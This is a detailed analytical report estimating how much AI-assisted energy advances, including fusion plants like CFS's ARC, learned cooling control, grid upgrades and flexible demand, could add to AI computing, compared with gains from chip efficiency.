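A gain of 1 requires only 17% of the full value, a gain of 10 requires 67%, and a gain of 50 requires 91%. This is why Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is confident that SPARC, the tokamak it is building in Massachusetts, will reach its first goal, a gain above 1. According to Shankland, the company designed SPARC to exceed a gain of 10, which leaves plenty of margin.

ARC, the power plant that CFS plans to build next, needs a much higher gain. *Steady state, core, operational optimization of an ARC-like tokamak* (2026) describes the current design as having 21.5 MW of outside heating and a predicted fusion power of roughly 900 to 1,300 MW, a gain of 42 to 60.

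Simulation can help by finding pulses that hold heat better. In the formula, a 10% improvement in confinement would raise a gain of 10 to almost 14. But the ARC design assumes confinement 10% worse than the standard formula fitted to earlier tokamaks predicts, according to the conference abstract *ARC Physics Basis Overview*.

### From fusion power to electricity for sale

Plasma gain leaves out most of the electricity that a plant uses. The turbines turn less than half of the heat into electricity, and some of that has to run the heating systems, pumps and refrigeration. *Enhanced alpha channeling with spin-polarized fuel* (2026) models ARC with 42% conversion efficiency and 100 MW for the plant's own use. With those figures, the power balance is:

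| | Low prediction | CFS's figure | High prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 900 MW | 1,100 MW | 1,300 MW |
| Outside heating, which also ends up as heat | 21.5 MW | 21.5 MW | 21.5 MW |
| Electricity from the turbines (42% of the total) | 387 MW | 471 MW | 555 MW |
| Electricity the plant uses | 100 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Electricity for sale | 287 MW | 371 MW | 455 MW |

In the middle column, a plasma gain of 51 becomes an electrical gain of only 4.7. CFS expects to sell 400 MW. Extra heat from nuclear reactions in the material around the plasma could account for the difference, although the plant also has to pause between pulses.

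The more detailed models generally predict lower fusion power, so ARC could fall well short of 400 MW. If better control or settings raised the fusion power by 10%, the plant could sell about 46 MW (12%) more, as long as its walls and turbines could handle the heat.

Plasma gain can be much higher than electrical gain. ITER may need another 300 MW of electricity to run, on top of the 50 MW of heating for its 500 MW of fusion, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). It has no turbines, but turbines as efficient as ARC's would produce about 230 MW, less than the machine would use. The National Ignition Facility in California, the only machine that has exceeded a plasma gain of 1, is much further from electrical gain because its lasers draw far more energy than they deliver to the fuel.

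### Heat on the walls

In the middle column of the table, about 240 MW stays in the plasma as heat and has to leave through its edge. Most of it flows along the magnetic field to the divertors, regions at the top and bottom of the chamber that also remove helium, the waste product of fusion. ARC is compact, so it has little wall area to absorb this heat.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *New physics papers lay firm foundation for CFS’ ARC fusion power plant* describes the company's solution, which is to add a little argon or neon to each divertor. The gas glows, spreading the heat over more of the wall and cooling the plasma until a layer of gas separates it from the surface. Too little gas would let the plasma touch the wall, and too much could cool the core and reduce fusion.

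Keeping that balance is a control problem, so it is one of the places where better software could matter most. DeepMind's work on spreading SPARC's exhaust heat addresses a similar problem, but nobody has measured how much learned control would help.

A controller for ARC will also have fewer sensors than one on an experimental tokamak, and the current design has no magnetic coils inside the vessel. *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate* (2026) tested a conventional, model-based way to keep ARC's plasma vertically stable using only the outer coils in 24 simulated cases. No experiments have followed yet.

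### One disruption a day

CFS is designing ARC to survive about one disruption a day, because preventing all of them would be extremely hard. When the control system detects a disruption coming, it will inject neon and hydrogen to radiate the plasma's heat in all directions.

ARC will run in 15-minute pulses with one-minute pauses, or 90 pulses a day, so one disruption a day means that about 1% of pulses fail. Disruptions will reduce the plant's output by about 1% if each one loses a single pulse, or by 4% if each one stops the plant for an hour. A perfect controller could therefore add between 4 and 17 MW to the average output of a 400 MW plant. It might help more by making the vessel last longer.

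The controllers that avoided tearing instabilities on DIII-D may be needed less on ARC. CFS plans to run ARC at a lower pressure relative to its magnetic field, where its models predict that tearing will be rare. Those predictions extrapolate from tokamaks whose plasmas were heated mostly from outside. *Constraints on the magnetic field evolution in tokamak power plants* (2025) cautions that such extrapolations don't override basic physics, and asks whether CFS should settle some of the control questions on SPARC before it fixes ARC's design.

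### Making tritium

A plasma producing 1.1 GW all year would burn about 62 kg of tritium. The world's civilian stock is a few tens of kilograms, mostly a by-product of one type of fission reactor, and half of it will decay in about 12 years. A fusion plant therefore has to make its own tritium.

A fusion plant would make its own tritium in a blanket, a layer around the plasma that contains lithium. When a neutron from the plasma hits a lithium nucleus, the nucleus can split into helium and tritium. Each fusion uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, but some neutrons escape or are absorbed by the steel. The blanket therefore needs a material such as beryllium, which can release two neutrons when one hits it. ARC's blanket is a tank of molten salt containing both lithium and beryllium. No fusion machine has yet made all of its own tritium.

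Plasma control can do little to change how many neutrons reach the lithium, because that depends on the blanket's shape and materials. But it could reduce the tritium in circulation by raising the small share of injected fuel that the plasma burns. *On the Relationship Between Plasma and Tritium Fuel Cycle* (2026) examines this connection. If ARC burned 2% of its tritium on each pass, operators would have to inject about 8.4 kg a day and recover nearly all of it from the exhaust. Doubling the burned share to 4% would halve the amount injected, so the plant could start with less tritium and use smaller processing equipment.

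### Neutron damage and maintenance

Neutrons carry four-fifths of the fusion energy out of the plasma. They make the surrounding metal brittle by knocking its atoms out of place and creating helium inside it, and they also make it radioactive. No existing neutron source can reproduce years of these conditions, so engineers don't know exactly how long a power plant's walls will last.

Given this uncertainty, the original proposal, *ARC* (2014), argued for making parts easy to replace, since they were expected to fail as engineers tried out materials. CFS still plans to replace the vacuum vessel periodically, using remotely operated machines because people won't be able to work near it.

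The plant could lose more output to these replacements than to disruptions. If a new vessel took three months to install and lasted two years, the plant would lose a ninth of its potential output. AI could suggest tougher alloys, and better robots could install the vessel faster. But an alloy that has to last two years in a reactor needs long testing under neutron bombardment, and simulations can't replace all of that testing until engineers have measurements to check them against.

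### Schedules in late 2026

| Project | Earlier plan | Plan in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Net fusion energy in 2025 | Net fusion energy in 2027 |
| ARC | 400 MW in the early 2030s | Unchanged |
| Helion's Polaris prototype | Net electricity as soon as 2024 | Some electricity from fusion, not necessarily net |
| Helion's Orion plant | Electricity for Microsoft by 2028 | "Initial operations" in 2028, full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |
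| ITER | First plasma in 2018, later 2025 | Deuterium fusion in 2035 |

SPARC is about two years behind the date CFS gave in 2021. The company's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, put it at 60% complete in July 2025, in a presentation called *Our Fusion Future*. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026) reports that it was about 80% complete by August 2026. At that rate, CFS would finish in about September 2027. Kaufman, in *‘It’ll take more’*, reports a company target of early to mid-2027. The target is possible, since these percentages are rough, but a demonstration of net energy could easily slip into 2028.

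ARC's target date has not changed so far, though most of the work remains. In November 2025, Mumgaard said the Virginia plant was 5–10% finished, according to Energy Connects' *Don’t Say ‘Nuclear’*. A month later, Axios' *Fusion isn't here — but leading startup is making construction progress* (2025) reported that CFS was still preparing data for its building permits, so the percentage probably referred mostly to design and preparation. CFS needs approval only from state regulators, which should be quicker than getting a federal nuclear license.

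ARC seems more likely to open in the middle or late 2030s than in 2033. It would open in 2033 if construction started in 2027 and took about six years, as SPARC's will have. But ARC is about two and a half times as wide as SPARC, and it needs a blanket, turbines and a system for replacing its vessel. CFS also wants to test its exhaust system on SPARC before it finalizes the last parts of ARC, so a delay to SPARC could delay ARC.

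Helion, a company in Washington State, has the earliest deadline. Its machines, which are not tokamaks, fire two plasmas into each other, squeeze them with magnets and try to recover electricity directly from the changing magnetic field. In 2023 Helion announced a contract to supply Microsoft with electricity from Orion, a plant of at least 50 MW. *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and "begin operations" by the end of 2028. It's unclear whether "begin operations" means supplying any electricity.

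In June 2026, Helion's Orion plant received two state licenses, which the company says are all the regulatory approvals it needs to build and operate the plant (World Nuclear News, *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone*, 2026). Stiffler's *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (2026) reports that the company raised another $35 million in September.

But two physics papers from 2026 question whether the approach can work. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Helion's design also requires the fuel's nuclei to stay much hotter than its electrons, and Karl Lackner found that they probably won't. Helion replies that it can recover energy before the nuclei cool, and more efficiently than older estimates suggest. Outsiders can't easily check this because Helion publishes less about its research than its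 competitors do. Better control software would not help much if Nicolas and Lackner are right.

ITER has been delayed the most, although assembly has recently gone well. Workers installed the sixth of nine sections of its core in July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule. They installed the seventh on November 25–26, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The last two should be in place by mid-2027. ITER will never supply electricity, so its schedule matters to AI only because other projects can learn from it.

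### How many plants AI would need

Google has agreed to buy 200 MW from the first ARC plant, half of its output, according to NEI Magazine. The Italian energy company Eni has also signed up as a customer. These contracts give CFS evidence of demand to show investors, but they don't make the plant easier to build.

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is the largest planned AI data center that Epoch AI tracks. With 2,263 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.2, it would need about 2.7 GW from the grid.

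| Demand | Power needed | Plants the size of ARC (400 MW) | Plants the size of Orion (50 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's contract with CFS | 0.2 GW | Half of one | 4 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, complete | 2.7 GW | 7 | 54 |
| American AI in 2030, on a high forecast | 100 GW | 250 | 2,000 |

These counts are for plants that always run at full power. If each ran 80% of the time, supplying a constant 100 GW would take about 310 ARC plants.

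Building that many would take a long time even after a success. If the first plant opened in 2033 and the number doubled every two years, there would be about 250 in 2049. Doubling every year would bring that forward to 2041, but CFS would have to open more than 120 plants in the last year.

### Cost

Outside experts disagree about when fusion will be commercial. NEI Magazine reports that many consider CFS's target too ambitious, while an analyst at BloombergNEF told Kaufman that investors increasingly expect fusion to matter in the next decade. In an MIT model of the European electricity system, fusion spreads between 2035 and 2050, followed by a second wave as old wind farms close.

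The cost of the first plants is unknown. ENR reported an estimated cost of $500 million for the SPARC complex, but CFS has raised $4 billion and says it will need more. Part of that money went into developing magnets and building a magnet factory, which later plants can share.

A better-studied question is how quickly the cost might fall. Economists use an experience rate, the percentage by which cost drops each time the total amount built doubles. Earlier projections for fusion assumed 8–20%. Tang, Noll and colleagues, in *Nuclear energy*, argue for 2–8%, because fusion plants are large, extremely complex and need some customization for each site, and technologies like that have historically become cheaper slowly. The 250 plants in the table would be about eight doublings from the first one:

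| Experience rate | Cost of the 250th plant, compared with the first |
|---|---|
| 2% | 85% |
| 8% | 51% |
| 20% | 17% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that governments should not rely on current fusion designs for clean energy. That conclusion applies less strongly to AI companies, because electricity makes up only about 7% of their computing costs. A company short of power might therefore accept expensive fusion. It would be much less willing to wait for it until the 2040s, since it could buy gas turbines or solar panels with batteries sooner.

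### If AI saved a year or two

Nobody has measured how much time AI has saved a fusion program. Google DeepMind gives no figure for the time its TORAX simulator has saved CFS. Commercial Fusion, a trade newsletter, describes the role of AI in operating actual reactors as still exploratory. AI could most plausibly save a year on SPARC. If it helps the operators reach high power and prove the exhaust system in fewer pulses, CFS can finalize ARC sooner.

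Suppose this saves one or two years. The table shows how much fusion capacity would exist at the end of 2035 if the number of ARC plants doubled every two years after the first.

| First ARC plant opens without AI's help | No time saved | One year saved | Two years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2033 | 0.8 GW | 0.8 GW | 1.6 GW |
| Start of 2036 | 0 | 0.4 GW | 0.4 GW |
| Start of 2039 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

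In the most favorable case, saving two years would add 0.8 GW by the end of 2035. Over the whole period, the plants would supply an extra 2.4 GW-years of electricity, which American AI would use in about nine days at 100 GW. In the cases that seem more likely, saving two years would add at most one plant before 2035.

The effect would be larger later. If fusion eventually grew to hundreds of gigawatts, reaching each level two years sooner would provide a lot of extra electricity. By then, though, companies may have found other ways to power their data centers.

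### Could AI speed up construction too?

Optimists expect AI to help with much more than control. Mumgaard told Fortune that the digital twin of SPARC should speed up ARC's development. AI could also search for better wall materials, design parts, write permit applications and plan the work on site. The 13 large magnets CFS had tested by August 2026 all performed almost identically, which is some evidence that parts of a tokamak suit factory production.

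How much time this saves depends on which steps get faster. A program with two years of design, five of construction and one of testing would take eight years. If AI halved the time for design and testing, it would take six and a half. If AI reduced both to nothing, it would still take five. Saving more than three years would require faster construction, so people and machines would have to make, move and weld very large pieces of metal more quickly.

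ITER is an extreme example because of its size and its many partners. All the large parts for its core have reached the site, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026), but its schedule leaves about eight years between installing the last section and fusing deuterium. Installing the sixth section took 30 hours and more than 100 people. The project credits its recent speedup to experience with the earlier sections. Robots directed by a very capable AI might eventually build a tokamak much faster, but someone would have to build the robots first. CFS is assembling SPARC with human crews.

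Even a finished plant has to wait for a grid connection. CFS applied to connect ARC to PJM's network in April 2026. If the process takes the four to six years typical in the US, ARC would be connected between 2030 and 2032.

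## How the energy gains compare with better chips

By the time ARC could connect to the grid, between 2030 and 2032, Nvidia will probably have released two more generations of AI chips. Newer chips do more calculations per joule, so a data center with a fixed power supply can also gain computing power by buying newer hardware. A cooling controller that adds 6% to a site's computing power matches only about two months of chip progress. Flexible demand could match about a year, and each of the other energy gains probably matches less than four months.

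### How quickly chips become more efficient

The usual estimate is that AI chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) compares leading chips in 16-bit arithmetic. It puts the H100 at up to 1.4 trillion calculations per joule, counting only the chip's own power.

The true rate may be somewhat lower. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of about 2.7 years, which means growth of only 29% a year. At 40% a year, efficiency would double in 2.1 years. In the same overview, Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020, which works out to 32% a year.

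*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the energy efficiency of whole systems, including their cooling, improved by 34% a year between 2019 and 2025, with a likely range of 25–43%. Almost all of the improvement came from newer chips. The paper also estimates that the average PUE of AI data centers fell from 1.31 in 2016 to 1.10 in 2025, which allows 19% more computing from the same power. Chips improving by 40% a year would match that gain in about six months.

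The energy efficiency of Nvidia's newest chips has also grown by less than 40% a year. The H100 is from the 2022 generation, Hopper. Blackwell, which includes the GB200, followed in 2024, and Rubin in 2026. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a blog post based on SemiAnalysis data, reports that 8-bit computing per watt rose by about 47% from Hopper to Blackwell and by about 83% from Blackwell to Rubin. Together, these gains amount to a 2.7-fold increase in roughly four years, or 28% a year.

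### The effect of number formats

Chips can store each number with 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits means rounding more, like writing pi as 3.14 instead of 3.14159. The chip then has less data to move and simpler arithmetic to do, so halving the number of bits roughly doubles its speed. AI developers moved from 32 to 16 bits in the late 2010s and have since been moving to 8.

Rubin shows how much the choice of format matters. NVIDIA lists its peak speed as 4,000 trillion calculations per second with 16 bits, 17,500 trillion with 8 and 35,000 trillion with 4. If Rubin is 83% more efficient than Blackwell with 8 bits, each chip must draw about 2,300 watts. Dividing the speeds by that power gives the following comparison with the H100, in trillions of calculations per joule:

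| Number format | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits on both chips | 1.4 | 1.7 | 5% |
| 8 bits on both chips | 2.8 | 7.6 | 28% |
| 16 bits on the H100, 8 on Rubin | 1.4 | 7.6 | 52% |
| 8 bits on the H100, 4 on Rubin | 2.8 | 15.2 | 52% |

These figures are approximate because the wattage is inferred. Still, a company that trained with 16 bits on both chips would gain very little from Rubin, while one that could also switch to fewer bits would do much better than the 40% trend.

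Chips can't keep getting more efficient for long by switching to lower-precision number formats. Epoch AI judges that developers had already captured most of the easy gains by 2025 and that there is little or no room to go below 4 bits. If efficiency grows more slowly as a result, the same energy gain will equal more months of chip progress.

### Useful work per watt

Calculations per joule can understate how much better a new chip is at running trained models. A chip has to read a large part of the model from memory to produce each piece of text, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

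Ratios like these depend heavily on the comparison. NVIDIA advertises that Rubin produces up to ten times as much text per megawatt as the GB200. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, point out that the tenfold figure compares Rubin with a GB200 running 2025 software. They compared it with the GB300, a later Blackwell chip, running software from July 2026:

| Speed for each user | Rubin's output per megawatt, compared with the GB300 |
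|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per second | About 2 times |
| About 200 tokens per second | About 4 times |
| 300 tokens per second | 5.4 times |

The last ratio is so high mainly because the GB300 can barely run the model at that speed. The Rubin data came from the cloud company CoreWeave, which tested a pre-production machine on one older model. Ibarra and colleagues had not verified the data. The results cover only inference.

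NVIDIA projects that Rubin will need a quarter as many chips as the GB200 to train one type of large model. Since each Rubin chip uses about 1.9 times as much power, this would mean roughly 2.1 times as much training per watt, fairly close to the 83% improvement in peak 8-bit efficiency.

### Price and total supply

A company with plenty of electricity cares more about the price of computing than about how much power it uses. Epoch AI estimates that the chip performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with a likely range of 36–66%. The estimate multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the number format used, so switching to a format with fewer bits doesn't count as progress by itself.

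Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $120 billion spent on AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Buyers spent 63% more in 2025 than in 2024 and got 91% more performance per dollar, so the total performance they bought was about three times as high.

The combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). It grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 came into wide use. Epoch AI thinks growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is weak, and any slowdown could be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

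### How much growth comes from power

Companies have increased AI computing mainly by using more electricity. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3 times a year. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months, or 2.3 times a year. Dividing one by the other gives the growth in computing per watt:

**3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4 times a year**

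Because the two factors multiply, logarithms give each one's share of the growth. Power's share is ln(2.3) ÷ ln(3.3), or about 70%, and efficiency's is the other 30%. The older data in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* give a similar split. Between 2019 and 2025, the performance of leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 each year and their power needs doubled, so power accounted for about three-quarters of the growth.

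The 1.4 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI doesn't measure most sites' computing capacity directly. It estimates a site's power, then multiplies that by the efficiency of the chips the owner probably uses. Dividing the result by power mostly returns the efficiency Epoch AI assumed.

The growth rates are also uncertain. When Epoch AI randomly varied its capacity estimates and dates within their likely errors, computing growth ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. With power growth held at 2.3 times a year, efficiency could have grown anywhere from not at all to 2.2 times a year.

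In November 2026 the New Carlisle site had the most power, but Colossus 2 had the most computing capacity, at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had expected New Carlisle to reach about 820,000 by June. If New Carlisle is still near that figure, Colossus 2 gets about twice as much computing from each megawatt, a much larger difference than any cooling system could make.

The chip specifications are therefore better evidence for the rate of improvement, and they suggest 28–40% a year. The conversions below use 40%, which makes the energy gains look slightly small. At 28%, each gain would equal about a third more months of chip improvement.

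### Energy gains in months of chip progress

If efficiency grows by 40% a year, the time that chips need to match an energy gain is:

**months = ln(gain) ÷ ln(1.4) × 12**

Here a gain of 6% means 1.06. Its logarithm is 0.058 and that of 1.4 is 0.336, so a 6% gain equals 2.1 months.

For methods that supply more electricity, the percentage depends on how much power AI would have without them. The table assumes 100 GW, the high forecast for American AI in 2030. It also assumes that AI data centers receive all the extra power, have enough chips to use it, and could not have found the power elsewhere. These last three assumptions probably make the gains look too large. But if American AI reached only 50 GW, the same extra power would be twice as large a percentage.

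| Change | Extra computing | Months of chip progress | Earliest date | Does the gain repeat? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned cooling control, peak PUE of 1.4 | 6% | 2 | Now | Mostly one-time | Medium |
| Learned cooling control, peak PUE of 1.2 | 3% | 1 | Now | Mostly one-time | Medium |
| Removing all overhead, from 1.4 or 1.2 | 40% or 20% | 12 or 6.5 | Not achievable | No | High, as a ceiling |
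| Better use of power lines (0–7 GW) | 0–7% | 0–2.4 | 1–2 years for a line, 2030 for the total | Once per line | Low |
| Faster connection studies (5–10 GW) | 5–10% | 1.7–3.4 | By 2030 | Mostly one-time | Low |
| Flexible demand (38 GW) | 38% | 11.5 | Now, in a few regions | No | Low |
| Fusion two years sooner (0.8 GW) | 0.8% | 0.3 | End of 2035 | Could grow later | Low |
| One year of better chips | 40% | 12 | New generation about every 2 years | Yes | High that it continues, medium on the rate |

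The 38 GW for flexible demand is half the Duke estimate of 76 GW, because that estimate doesn't include limits on power lines. Flexible demand is the only energy method in the table that could plausibly match a year of chip progress, and it could do so only once.

Fusion is worth about nine days in this comparison, even on ARC's most favorable schedule. The true figure is probably smaller, because AI will probably use more than 100 GW by 2035.

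All these gains are even smaller relative to the total growth in computing, which also comes from buying more chips and finding more power for them. The largest site's capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, or 6% in about 18 days.

### Counting only AI's contribution

The table compares AI-driven energy gains with all chip progress, most of which comes from human engineers, new factories and better manufacturing equipment. A comparison of whether AI helps computing more through energy or through chips should count only the gains that AI causes in each.

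Counting only AI's share lowers some of the energy figures a lot. Dynamic line ratings work without machine learning, and flexible demand depends mostly on regulators, contracts and batteries. Nobody has measured AI's share. If AI accounts for a quarter of the gains from power lines, connection studies and flexible demand, and all of the gains from learned cooling control, its contribution would add up to roughly five to seven months of chip progress by 2030, assuming the gains don't overlap.

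Chips will have about four years of progress in that time. The gains from AI's work on chips would match those from its work on energy if AI caused about an eighth of that progress. To do this, AI would have to make chips around 4% more efficient each year than they would otherwise have been.

Google DeepMind's AlphaChip is one of the best-known examples of AI improving computing. It uses reinforcement learning to arrange the blocks of a chip so that the wires between them are short, which saves energy and time. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPUs, its own AI chips. Outside researchers have disputed whether AlphaChip beats conventional layout software, and wire length alone isn't enough to work out how much more computing the whole chip does per watt.

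AlphaEvolve uses language models to write programs, tests them automatically and improves the best ones. It simplified an arithmetic circuit for a TPU, but its measured benefits are mostly in software. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and that faster code cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. Those gains are worth about 8 and 11 days of chip progress, respectively. The scheduling gain is as large as the gain from saving 1% of IT power at a site with a peak PUE of 1.4, which is about what Zhan and colleagues' cooling controller achieved.

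Judging by these figures alone, AI has probably added more potential computing through energy than through chips. But AlphaEvolve's results are from 2025 and cover only a few tasks, and AI can contribute to every new generation of chips. If more capable systems made each generation 10% more efficient, they would add about 5% a year and pass the one-eighth threshold.

AI's energy work can take effect sooner than its chip work, because an operator can install a cooling controller at a working site, while a better chip design must first be tested and manufactured. Even a finished chip takes time to reach customers. Nvidia presented its Rubin chip in detail in January 2026 (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin*) but had booked no sales of it by the end of its fiscal quarter in July. Chip designs that AI improves now can therefore add computing power for only part of the time before 2030.

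### Why a data center needs both

Power and chips are complements, so more of one makes the other more valuable. The 43 MW that a better cooling controller could free at a 1 GW site would run GB200 chips equivalent to about 52,000 H100s. The same power would run Rubin chips equivalent to about 96,000 H100s, assuming similar overhead for servers and networking.

Freed power also lets an owner add new chips without retiring old ones. Suppose a rack of H100s does one unit of computing, and a rack of Rubin chips drawing the same power does 2.7. Installing the Rubin rack in newly powered space adds 2.7 units, while replacing the H100 rack with it adds only 1.7, because the owner loses the old rack's computing. The same spending on new servers therefore adds about 1.6 times as much computing when freed power is available to run them.

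A data center benefits from more efficient chips only when it installs them, and companies keep their chips for years. Epoch AI found that a median of 3.9 years passed between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. But better software can improve chips that are already running. Rubin's advantage over the GB200 is smaller with 2026 software than with 2025 software because engineers learned to use the older chip better.

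For a company that is short of chips, lowering PUE from 1.40 to 1.32 only saves money. It reduces the electricity bill by 5.7% and the total cost of computing by 0.4%. If the company spends the savings on computing, the gain is equivalent to about four days of progress in performance per dollar, instead of two months of progress in efficiency.

IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that bottlenecks have tightened in both energy supply chains and advanced chip manufacturing. AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026) describes a model in which the number of chips limited American AI output at 2024 levels, but power becomes the limit by 2028, which matches Anthropic's forecast. The model is very rough, since it estimates that 2024's energy could have supported over 350 times the actual output.

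### What companies do with the savings

Companies usually use efficiency gains to do more computing. Ostrovsky reports that better hardware and software have made it much cheaper to train and run a model of a given ability, but that companies have built much larger models, which attract more customers. Electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose by 50% in 2025, according to the IEA.

Some power-saving products are explicitly meant to make room for more chips. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* says the company's power-management software can fit up to 40% more chips within the same power capacity. This is plausible because AI data centers draw only 60–80% of their capacity on average, and software that prevents too many chips from peaking at once can use some of the rest.

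The 40% is not a gain in peak computing, though. NVIDIA puts 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100 MW site that uses this software. At 2,300 watts each, the chips alone could draw 92 MW, leaving only 8 MW for servers, networking and cooling, so the software would have to hold many of the chips below full power.

Epoch AI finds that AI chips' energy efficiency and performance per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so each dollar spent on chips still buys hardware that draws roughly the same power. If spending on chips rises by 63%, as it did in 2025, the year's new chips need about 63% more power than the previous year's. Efficiency doesn't reduce the total power needed unless companies stop increasing their budgets.

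Electricity use grew much more slowly than digital services in the 2010s, according to Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026*. Companies saved energy by moving their computing from inefficient server rooms to large cloud data centers, which had better cooling and kept their servers busier. AI companies mostly start in efficient buildings, so they can't repeat that improvement. As long as demand for AI computing exceeds supply, an operator that frees a megawatt will probably use it to run more chips, if it can get them.

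## What an energy-only AI must know, and what its results do for AI training

An AI can free electricity for more chips without knowing what the chips compute. Controllers for plasma and cooling work from physical measurements alone. Managing flexible demand could add far more computing, but it also requires information about people's habits and AI workloads. Some of the newer tools in energy research are general systems that companies also use to build AI.

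### What each system needs to know

The plasma controller on the Swiss tokamak TCV needed no information about people or AI. Degrave and colleagues gave their network 34 measurements of magnetic flux, 38 of the local magnetic field and 20 based on the currents in the coils. The network's targets were also physical, such as a plasma current and a set of points on the plasma's outline. Adishchev and colleagues report that researchers have since used reinforcement learning for magnetic control on at least four other machines.

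The cooling controller that Zhan and colleagues built comes close to this. It receives the temperature and humidity of the aisles, the temperatures of the server racks, the air and water temperatures at each cooling unit, and the servers' power use. Most of these readings change when the servers work harder, but the controller doesn't need information about what the servers are computing. A training run and a video service that draw the same power in the same servers need the same cooling. A much more capable system might infer from a long record of server power that people use the servers less at night, but it wouldn't need that conclusion to control the cooling.

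Power grids are harder to separate from people. Solving the power flow problem requires only the megawatts at each bus, and rating a line requires only the weather and the properties of the wire. But someone also has to forecast demand, which requires predicting what people will do. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes a British trial in which Emerald AI's software reduced a data center's power use to help supply a "national tea break", when people across the country switch on their kettles at once. Under Kumar and Garrabrant's broad definition, a forecaster that has learned when people make tea contains a human model, though one much too crude to help anyone manipulate a person. Developers could leave forecasting to a separate program and give the energy AI only the hourly totals.

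Flexible data centers also need information about AI. In the Phoenix trial, every job was labeled with how much it could slow down. According to Coskun (2025), the trial used a platform for training AI models to manage its jobs, a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments to collect data, and commercial forecasts of grid demand. A scheduler could in principle use only each job's power draw and tolerance for delay, but someone would still have to measure how training and inference respond to a power cap and supply the results.

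The table sets these needs beside the extra computing estimated earlier, most of it by 2030.

| System | What engineers must supply | Information about people | Information about AI | Possible extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma control | Magnetic and electrical measurements, target shapes | None | None | 0.8% by the end of 2035, if fusion comes two years sooner |
| Cooling control | Temperatures, water and air conditions, server power | None | Total power only | 3–6% |
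| Better use of power lines | Weather, network data, demand | Demand forecasts | None | 0–7% |
| Faster connection studies | Network models, applications, grid rules | Written documents | None | 5–10% |
| Flexible demand | Demand forecasts, job priorities, response to power caps | Demand forecasts | Yes | 38% |

The largest gain comes from the system that needs the most information about people and AI, though much of that gain depends on new rules and batteries. The two systems that fit a strict physics-only restriction offer a combined gain of at most 6% this decade.

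### Limits that engineers forget to state

A system that knows nothing about people doesn't know what they want to protect. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how an early controller for the TCV tokamak kept a plasma stable for two seconds but strained some auxiliary coils. Engineers can find such limits so obvious that they forget to include them in the training objective. The team removed the auxiliary coils from the network's control and retrained it, and the new version worked without straining them.

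The chiller controller that Luo and colleagues tested needed 83 written constraints for the same reason. An AI that designed whole power systems would need many more. If it had to find the fastest way to supply a data center, it might choose gas turbines next to a neighborhood, because it would not have learned that people breathe the exhaust. If engineers leave information about people out of an AI's training data, they have to specify more of what people care about.

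### General tools in energy research

The partnership between Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) uses both narrow and general tools. The TORAX simulator models only plasma behavior. To search for good ways to run the SPARC tokamak, Google DeepMind combines TORAX with either reinforcement learning or AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini language models. AlphaEvolve can propose changes to a plan, and TORAX can simulate and score the results. Because Gemini was trained on a great deal of human writing, the combination of AlphaEvolve and TORAX isn't a domain-restricted AI, even when its task is purely plasma physics.

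A general tool can also improve a narrow one. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the tool helped raise the share of cases in which a neural network found a feasible answer to the full AC power flow problem from 14% to over 88%. This figure doesn't measure savings in money or power, because a feasible answer isn't necessarily a cheap one. Once trained, the neural network needs only grid data, so an operator could use it without giving any AI at the site access to information about people.

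The same tool speeds up AI directly. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the tool made one important operation in Gemini 23% faster and a widely used program for running language models up to 32.5% faster. By 2026 Google was using it regularly to design its next AI chips, and the payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. It has been generally available to Google's cloud customers since July 2026, according to Nawalgaria, a Google product manager.

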